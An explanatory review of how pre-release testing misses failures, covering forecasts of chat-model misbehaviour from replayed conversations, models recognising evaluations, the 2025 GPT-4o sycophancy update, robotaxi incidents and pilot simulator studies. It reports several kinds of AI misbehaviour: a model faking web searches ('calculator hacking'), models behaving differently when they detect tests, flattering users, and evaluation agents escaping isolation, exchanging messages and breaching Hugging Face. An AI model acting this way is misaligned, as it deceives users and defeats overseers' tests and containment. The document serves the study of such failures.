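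The simulation's forecasts were more accurate on average than those based on the hard prompts. The researchers turned hard-prompt scores into rates by fitting a line for each kind of misbehaviour, using the three earlier models. The simulation was closer for six of nine kinds, and an average advantage as large as the one they found would arise by chance about 5% of the time. That figure was 13% for the forecasts they had registered before release. After seeing the outcomes, they also corrected two mistakes in their data, both of which had favoured the simulation, and they say the final result shouldn't count as confirmation.

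### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new form of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. They report that the audit in step 3 would have found it before release. The replayed conversations contained no examples of it, because the earlier model hadn't behaved that way, and nobody had written a prompt to provoke it. This is good evidence that replays can expose an unrehearsed failure, but it is a single case, found in retrospect, and the behaviour was fairly common.

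Once the researchers had a name and marking instructions for calculator hacking, they could forecast its rate, but their forecast for GPT-5.4 was far too low. They predicted that the rate would fall from the previous model's 11.0 per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2. Using the previous model's rate as the forecast would have been much more accurate.

The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. This result covers only kinds that occur at least once in about 35,000 replies, and it assumes that the audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 replies.

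### Changed conversations or an unfaithful replay

A forecast can go wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release:

forecast ÷ actual rate = (forecast ÷ rate in replays of its own conversations) × (rate in those replays ÷ actual rate)

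The first bracket uses the same model and replay software, and only the conversations differ. The second uses the same model and the same source of conversations, so any large gap comes from the replay.

If the replay had been perfectly faithful, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Flaws in the replay must therefore have thrown off the calculator-hacking forecast by at least a factor of eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their software differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, and they say they have since fixed this. If they're right, better engineering can remove many of the largest errors, though the study includes no chat forecasts made after the fix.

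Changes in the conversations may matter more in other releases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products, and the conversations came from only a few months apart. The researchers caution that their results don't show how well the method would work if a model's abilities jumped suddenly. Rates of misbehaviour also varied while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed between models. The researchers think sampling only the most recent conversations might have helped.

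### Simulated tools for agents

Replaying a case is harder when the model is an agent. If a new version of the refund agent checks the ledger during a replay, something has to supply the ledger data. The testers can't connect the agent to the real payment service, because it might send real money, and they can't easily rebuild every system as it was at that moment last month.

Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used its coding agent, Codex, with GPT-5.4, and replayed them with GPT-5.5. A separate copy of GPT-5.4 made up the tools' results, and the researchers gave it four aids:

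- the original session, so that it could repeat the earlier result when the agent made the same request
- a copy of the code from the time of the session, in which it could run commands
- a searchable database of past requests to tools and the results
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

The simulator could also use the original session to reproduce temporary faults, such as a service that briefly stopped responding. The researchers note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so a simulation in which everything works could be misleading. The original session is less useful once the new model takes different actions from the old one.

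To measure how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the researchers had tuned the instructions for both the simulator and this judge over eight rounds, and a different judge might still spot the difference.

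Developers need a simulation in which the agent misbehaves as often as it does in reality. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own coding sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. They forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but they don't report whether it did.

Making a test more realistic doesn't always change its result. In a 2026 project from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, researchers gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to build its tests from. The tests' average realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but how often models exploited flaws in the scoring did not change significantly.

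### Public conversations and outside checks

Outside researchers can't repeat the main study because it used private conversations from OpenAI's users. Williams and colleagues therefore tried making forecasts from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time.

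In Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, forecasts based on WildChat had errors about 37 times as large for six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, including lying about tools, as for the other kinds. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools. Even so, GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking in the WildChat replays was similar to its rate in real use.

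Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies by how often they misbehaved. Petri, the automated auditing program, had scored 11 of the same models, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This is surprising because Petri stages unusual, high-stakes scenarios, while WildChat is mostly everyday chat. Perhaps models that behave well in everyday chat also behave well when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults, which would make them less useful for judging rare, serious failures than testers would hope. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that their judge, an OpenAI model, may have favoured OpenAI's models.

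The same concern applies to the whole study. OpenAI trained the models, chose the categories, supplied the marking model and holds the data. No outside group seems to have replicated the results yet. It counts in the study's favour that the researchers published a failed prediction and corrections that hurt their own case. Outsiders can run the WildChat replays on any model they can query, but only a developer can supply the rates in real use needed to check the results.

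### How often models can recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model read each finished conversation and judge whether it came from a test or from real use. They also checked GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment, and for "metagaming" (any reasoning about how people might be overseeing or scoring it).

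| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics exam) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

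The traditional tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations looked much like real ones because everything except the last reply came from a real conversation.

The first column measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't show that it considers the question unprompted. Even the 26.80% for scheming tests comes mostly from one large test, in which GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test 44% of the time. In eight of the fifteen scheming tests, its reasoning never mentioned one.

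Rates also differ between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, mentioned being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models, according to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports scores from the company Neo Research ranging from 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 60% for Kimi K2.6. These percentages come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly with GPT-5.2's.

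### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's awareness of being tested. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that covert harmful behaviour became more common when this awareness was removed and less common when it was added. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites a similar experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem, in which altering a model's internal activations changed how often it complied with harmful requests. It also cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more often and got better safety scores. Those studies are weaker evidence, since an obviously dangerous request could prompt both the refusal and the remark about a test.

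Other researchers have found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that stated awareness had a limited effect on behaviour. It also cites a 2025 comparison of 25 models by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five models' compliance rates differed by more than 1% depending on whether they seemed to be under observation.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating all awareness of being tested as the same. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its boundaries. An average over both kinds of awareness could show almost no effect even if each had a large one.

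*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests that a model that behaves better in tests may be giving researchers what they seem to want, rather than hiding a plan. In experiments on an openly available OpenAI model, steering its activations towards sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering them towards scheming. The motive makes little difference to a forecast, because the test gives the wrong rate in either case.

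Developers can't rule out that a model has recognised a test just by reading its reasoning. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the openly available models it surveyed almost never mentioned a test, but a model might recognise one without writing that down. Reassuring the model may not be enough either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that produced a marker more often when it seemed to be in a test. Telling the model that the situation was not a test nearly eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, possibly because a model can be tested while deployed.

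Some evaluators already withhold judgement when a model appears to detect that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned tests so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

### What past conversations can't contain

Replays avoid most of the signs of a test, but they are still a sample. OpenAI doesn't expect the method, at the scale of its experiments, to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A million replays would have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, yet that failure would happen about 100 times in a billion real conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskiest conversations and adjusting the estimated failure rate to account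 for this. Testers could also try extreme-value forecasts, which extrapolate from the worst inputs in a sample. Both approaches need past conversations that can lead to the failure.

Replaying more old conversations will not reveal a failure whose conditions have never occurred. If the shop gives its refund agent a new power to issue store credit, last month's cases will contain no customers who have worked out how to exploit it. Williams and colleagues list other changes that would make old conversations a poor guide, including new tools, world events and seasonal habits.

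The researchers also simulated only the next reply. In early experiments, adding further turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts of average rates, but some harms build up over many exchanges. A replay could show the refund agent telling a customer to dispute a charge with the bank, but not several hundred customers disputing charges in one day or the card company suspending the shop's account.

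Marking may also become harder, because several of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour depend on intent, which the marking model judges from the new model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model's reasoning no longer reveals when it is being dishonest, the forecast and the check after release could both miss the same cases.

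Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, accepts that some failures will appear only once people use a model, and describes how another model can find them from users' responses. A developer that releases a model in stages can look for such failures while it has fewer users.

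## Incidents in which AI systems met conditions their tests had left out

Trying a new model on a few users first doesn't guarantee that the developer will notice its faults. In April 2025, OpenAI tried an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on a small group of users before the full release. It began withdrawing the update four days after that release started.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

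The update made GPT‑4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update changed how OpenAI used feedback, how the model remembered users and how recent its data was. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting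 sycophancy.

It would be natural to suppose that OpenAI tested only the separate changes. In fact it also tested the combined model, in several ways:

| Test | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of prompts | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
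| Conversations with expert testers | How the model feels to use | Some said it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't become part of the release process. People were also using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, but OpenAI hadn't made this use a main focus.

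Another weakness of the user trial was that it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the update had also turned into a reward. Training had therefore pushed the model towards answers that users approve of, and a model that had learned to flatter people would be likely to pass the trial.

The sycophancy was too common for testers to have missed it by bad luck, and they didn't need an untried combination of conditions to bring it out. It had very probably appeared in the trial, where it helped the model's scores. The refund agent's emails about banks would also have passed the shop's tests, because nobody was checking for that kind of harm. OpenAI, however, had already thought of sycophancy but hadn't built a test for it.

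A few testers felt uneasy about the update, but every measurement looked good, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI now calls that the wrong decision. The testers' unease looks like a clear warning in hindsight, but how much weight it deserved at the time depends on how often they had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. It was strong evidence if they had never said this before, but told OpenAI very little if they say it about most updates. OpenAI doesn't give that history.

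OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days after the full release, and by the Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on the Monday. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when testers' judgement is the only evidence. It expects its tests to sometimes lag behind what it learns from real use.

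### Waymo's robotaxis in a power cut

OpenAI's testers could have found sycophancy by examining one conversation at a time, but Waymo's trouble in San Francisco arose from hundreds of cars sharing the same streets and staff.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the affected area. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis there. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but sometimes a car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these checks out of caution when it first offered rides, and that they worked well in smaller outages. Waymo therefore already had experience with both dark traffic lights and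 requests for help.

According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator, traffic lights began failing around noon, and its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo started calling some cars back because its own facilities were losing power. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation from remote staff rose well above their usual level. Staff took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

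Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, gave a different account of the first hours. She testified at a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began almost immediately. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, her staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times that day, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

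A queue can fail suddenly like this even if every request is easy to answer. In an invented example, 20 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 40 a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, cars hardly have to wait. If requests rise by two-thirds, to 50 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next to arrive will wait seven and a half minutes.

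Waymo's cars usually need help for unrelated reasons, so their requests are spread out over time. The power cut made many of them need help at the same time. It also clogged the streets around them, disrupted Waymo's depots and gave the emergency services more to do. Waymo told the hearing that it has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

SFCTA writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled that day, but Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops, not cars. Only 829 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 pm, so some must have stopped more than once. A stop counted if it lasted at least two minutes and the car couldn't proceed without outside help. Waymo adds that some of these stops were unrelated to dark traffic lights, and that more than 96% ended when the car drove away by itself. People had to retrieve the cars in at least 63 cases.

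Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, so a test of one car at one dark traffic light would have been reassuring, and repeating it thousands of times wouldn't have revealed the queue. To find it, testers would have had to combine hundreds of cars, one outage and a fixed number of assistants, all of them familiar conditions. Neither of Waymo's accounts mentions such a test. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. A post from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points to images of robotaxis blocking one another and suggests that such gridlock may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent.

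Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. Both measures should help in the next power cut but may help less in an earthquake, when cars might send requests about rubble or closed roads instead. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants companies to have backup remote staff for catastrophes.

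State regulators asked Waymo in May 2026 for its procedures to protect riders during operational disruptions. They approved its expansion to more of California that August, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco outage. The commission's staff answered that the objection was outside their authority because the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars can operate safely on public roads.

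### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Two years earlier, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. A person driving a Nissan in the next lane first hit the woman, who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

Cruise (2024) published two investigations that it had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines:

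| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
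| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see it already pulling over |
| 5.8 | Its software detects a slipping wheel and begins another stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Cruise's software could either keep a car still after a collision or move it out of traffic. After one car hit a pedestrian, two errors led the software to move it. The software had lost track of the pedestrian's exact position, so it classified a frontal collision as a side collision, for which its response was to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where that manoeuvre should have ended, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place. The car would probably have stayed still if the software had made only one of these errors. It dragged the pedestrian 20 feet and stopped only because her body resisted its movement and a wheel slipped. Otherwise, it might have dragged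 her up to 100 feet.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact either. But Koopman points out that the car could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane, and that companies promote robotaxis partly on their fast reactions. Exponent also writes that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking what had happened. Koopman likewise thinks the car should at least have needed a person's permission before it moved again.

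Exponent found no broken hardware and no software defect that would explain the accident. The investigators treated Cruise's safety practices as outside their task, so their findings don't show what kinds of collision Cruise had rehearsed. Some Cruise staff told Quinn Emanuel that it was unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact, using phrases such as "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that robotaxis will inevitably meet dangerous events that other people cause, and must respond reasonably to the vast majority of them.

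Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the same problem could have led to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive between 30 million and 300 million miles without such a collision to show that the rate was no higher. A test of one million miles would have had a 90% to 99% chance of including no such collision.

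Road testing was therefore very unlikely to expose the problem, which arose from a rare combination of a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car, a misjudged point of impact and an error in the map. If testers had staged that combination, the car might well have moved every time. After the accident, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and simulating comparable situations. It then changed the software and reported that the new version would have stayed still. Cruise could evidently study such collisions in its simulator once somebody knew which ones to try, so the absence of this combination from its tests mattered more than the number of miles driven.

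In both robotaxi incidents, the harmful step was a fallback, an action designed for when a car is unsure or has hit something. Waymo's cars stopped and waited, and Cruise's car pulled over. A fallback runs only after something unusual has happened, so everyday driving rarely tests it, and by then the surroundings may not be what its designers expected. A simulated crash that ends at the moment of impact doesn't test the fallback that would follow.

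### When the test environment fails

A robotaxi company can simulate a crash without hurting anyone. Developers who test whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks also depend on keeping the test separate from the outside world, but in 2026 that separation failed several times.

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some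 dating back to April.

The designers of these evaluations were measuring what the agents could do, and relied on the test environment to contain the consequences. But the environment could also fail under conditions nobody had tried, and a clean record in earlier evaluations didn't guarantee that it would contain more capable or more numerous agents. Monitoring was part of the problem too. The attack took place on 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident and press coverage of it. Testers who don't notice that agents have left the test environment may also record the test's result as if nothing had gone wrong.

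### What incident reports leave out

Most of the evidence about these incidents comes from the companies responsible, which had reasons to leave things out. More than 100 Cruise employees knew that one of the company's cars had dragged a pedestrian before its representatives met officials the day after the accident. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the representatives meant to disclose the dragging by playing a video but didn't mention it aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later, saying that it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

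Waymo at first claimed that the number of stops was confidential. At a conference with the state regulator in January 2026, its representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the number of stops three weeks later. At the city's hearing in March, it still declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it had for each remote assistant. Outsiders would need that ratio to work out how large an outage the staff could have handled.

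Even a complete and honest report covers only a failure that got through. One such report is enough to prove that a gap existed, and a good one shows how it arose. It can't show how well testing works in general, which depends on a second number:

share caught before release = failures caught ÷ (failures caught + failures missed)

Suppose one developer's tests catch 99 serious failures and miss one, while another's catch one and miss one. If each developer publishes a report on the failure it missed, the public sees one incident from each, even though the first caught 99% of its failures and the second caught 50%. Developers have little reason to announce a failure they fixed before anyone was hurt.

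The number of failures missed is also uncertain. People notice a robotaxi blocking an ambulance or a chatbot that suddenly praises everything they write, but they may never notice a model that gives slightly bad advice once in 100,000 conversations. Even when they do, a single bad answer seldom leads to a public investigation. This may be why none of the three main incidents here is a simple case of too few test runs. We therefore can't estimate from well-documented incidents how common each way of missing a failure is.

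Published examples of tests that caught an unusual sequence before an accident are harder to find. The clearest are the simulated near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found in prototypes of ACAS X, including the three-aircraft conflict and the cases that the older system would have avoided. However, the developers already knew about the three-aircraft problem.

These examples show that testing can find failure sequences before they cause harm, but the examples are also a biased sample, because researchers who develop a search method tend to publish what it found. To calculate the share of serious failures that testing catches, developers would have to record every one they find before release, along with the test that found it, and compare that list with the failures that appear later in use.

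## Simulator experiments with pilots and reactor operators

In a simulator, researchers can give every pilot the same emergency and count how many handle it, a proportion that incident reports can't show. They can also vary how the pilots practised beforehand to measure transfer of training, which is how far practice in one situation improves performance in another.

An event can be unfamiliar because it is unexpected or because it is new. It is unexpected if the pilot has practised it but doesn't know it is about to happen, like an engine failure on a routine flight. It is new if the pilot has never practised it, or has practised only its parts. A new event isn't always unexpected, because an instructor can warn the pilot that one is coming.

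### Startle, surprise and mental models

*Startle Effect Management* (2018) distinguishes startle from surprise, two terms that people in aviation often use interchangeably. NLR, the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, carried out the study with the airline KLM for EASA, the European aviation regulator. Startle is a reflex triggered by something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. The eyes blink, the muscles tense and the heart speeds up. The reflex lasts at most about a second and a half, but it can disrupt a complex physical task for up to ten seconds.

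Surprise is a mismatch between what someone expects and what they perceive. It can occur without a loud noise, and even when the cause is something failing to happen. It usually lasts longer than startle because the person has to work out what is going on.

A pilot relies on a mental model, which some researchers call a frame, of what the aircraft is doing, why, and what it will do next. It guides which instruments the pilot looks at and how the pilot interprets them. Suppose the airspeed reading falls steadily after take-off. A pilot who thinks the aircraft is really slowing down will lower the nose, while one who suspects a faulty instrument will check whether the climb rate and ground speed are consistent with the reading. Switching from the first interpretation to the second takes mental effort, and stress makes it harder.

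Startle fades by itself within seconds. A surprised pilot may stay confused until they think of a better explanation, and practice might make it easier to find one.

### Familiar failures at unexpected moments

Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. They simulated a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and an engine failure, all of which airline pilots practise. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about their 2013 paper, reports that all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies came as they do in training. The pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in unfamiliar forms.

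Geven thinks pilots in ordinary drills practise responding to an emergency but not recognising it, because they know which one is coming.

The 2013 paper didn't report checking whether the pilots were surprised. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) noted this in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* and included such a check in their own experiment. They gave 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

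The pilots first had a briefing on the recovery procedure and practised on eight upsets, four of them stalls. They repeated the last one until they got it right. The researchers told them that the expected stall would come as they crossed a landmark. Before the surprise stall, the researchers led them to believe that a different experiment, about illusions of movement, had begun. Just as the stall started, the researchers asked the pilots to look down at a scale and rate how sick they felt. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

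The researchers checked four steps of the recovery:

| Recovery step | Pilots who met it when they expected the stall | Pilots who met it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle before using the other controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down promptly and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim control to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

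Fourteen pilots met fewer of the criteria when surprised, six met the same number, and none met more. They rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 for the unexpected stall and 1.4 for the expected one. Their startle ratings rose less, from 1.2 to 4.3, and their anxiety didn't rise significantly. Surprise therefore probably contributed more to the missed steps than fear did.

The surprised pilots took an average of 4.1 seconds to respond instead of 2.0. Some of that delay may be the time they took to look up from the sickness scale. Having to look up is a less convincing explanation for any failure to use the trim, because a pilot can use it at any point in the recovery.

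All 20 pilots recovered safely both times. They had also missed many steps when they knew the stall was coming, so the practice hadn't made them fully proficient. Landman and colleagues accept that more thorough training might have helped them do better when the stall was unexpected. In one scenario from *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, a study for the FAA, the American regulator, fewer than a quarter of airline pilots strictly followed the stall procedure from their briefing. This result is hard to interpret for the same reason, since some of them might have departed from the procedure even with a warning.

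The pilots in these experiments knew how to handle the failures they faced. The experiments show that a person's correct response in a predictable drill is a poor guide to what they will do without warning, even when the failure is the same.

### Practising in an unpredictable order

Airline pilots have to pass standardised checks, and their training for these can be just as predictable. In 2018, researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research institute, published an experiment on whether less predictable practice prepares pilots better. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type few of them knew well.

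When one engine of such an aircraft fails, the other pulls the aircraft to one side and makes it roll. The pilot can correct this with the rudder and other control surfaces, but these work less well as the aircraft slows down. Below about 80 knots they can no longer counteract an engine at high power. This makes landing difficult, because a pilot who adds power to stay in the air may lose control.

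Each pilot flew 14 practice runs in about half an hour. Six were take-offs with an engine failure, four were low passes over the runway with an engine failure, and four were low passes with a rudder fault. For ten pilots, the researchers grouped the runs by type, repeated them with little variation, and explained each fault and the right response beforehand. For the other ten, they mixed the types and varied the wind and the timing of the faults. They told these pilots only that something would go wrong, and explained the fault after the first attempt.

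In the main test, the pilots took off from an unfamiliar airport in a crosswind. The right engine gradually lost power, the left one faltered for three seconds, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised engine and rudder faults separately but had never faced both at once, and nobody had shown them how to land with both. The refund agent's case likewise combined familiar faults, a missing confirmation and a late ledger, in a new way.

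| Measure | Predictable practice | Varied practice | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Yes |
| Power on the good engine as the speed fell to 80 knots | 56% | 19% | Yes |
| Share of the final stage spent using unequal engine power to steady the aircraft | 18% | 46% | Yes |
| How easy the events were to understand (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 4.0 | Yes |
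| Surprise (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Startle (1 to 5) | 2.7 | 2.1 | No |
| Time to name the engine failure | 20.5 seconds | 22.0 seconds | No |
| Time to name the rudder fault | 24.1 seconds | 10.9 seconds | No |

Of the eight pilots in the predictable group who missed the runway, four lost control in the air and four came down elsewhere. Three pilots in the group added power when they lost control, which made the loss of control worse. The last row of the table shows a large gap, but only 12 of the 20 pilots named the rudder fault, so chance could easily explain the gap.

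The researchers also gave both groups a surprise unrelated to their practice. After take-off, the airspeed indicator began to read too low, and the error grew by one knot every second. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to identify the problem and the predictable group took 136 seconds, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Varied practice clearly helped when the pilots could apply the principles they had practised, but the experiment gives no good evidence that it helped with surprises in general. With ten pilots in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit.

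The small groups also make the main result imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 56% to nearly 100% after varied practice, and from 3% to 56% after predictable practice. Varied practice was very probably better, but its real advantage could be much smaller than the observed nine landings to two. The experiment also can't show which change mattered, because the varied group had more diverse faults, a mixed order and less warning at the same time. The pilots took the test straight after practising, so nobody knows whether the advantage would have lasted until their next training session.

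Bad habits can carry over from practice too. In a later Dutch experiment, two groups of 20 airline pilots practised stall recovery. One group deliberately flew past the stall warnings before recovering, which showed them how a full stall feels but also meant they practised waiting. The other group began each exercise from a paused simulation and had to recover as soon as it started. In a surprise test afterwards, the first group pushed the nose down less forcefully and felt more time pressure than the second.

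An experiment with 16 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator compared test pilots, who meet unusual conditions as part of their job, with airline pilots. Test pilots took 23 seconds on average to react to unreliable airspeed readings, and airline pilots took 43. But companies also choose test pilots for their skill, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from experience with unusual conditions.

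### Teaching a response to any surprise

If varied practice mainly helps with related events, pilots may also need a method that works for any surprise. NLR cites an earlier experiment by Janeen Kochan, who exposed pilots to unexpected events in a Learjet used as an in-flight simulator. Pilots with more flying expertise didn't handle the events significantly better. Pilots with good judgement, meaning skill at predicting the consequences of an event, did better even if they had little expertise. This suggests that some of what pilots need isn't specific to any one emergency, but it doesn't show that an airline can teach it.

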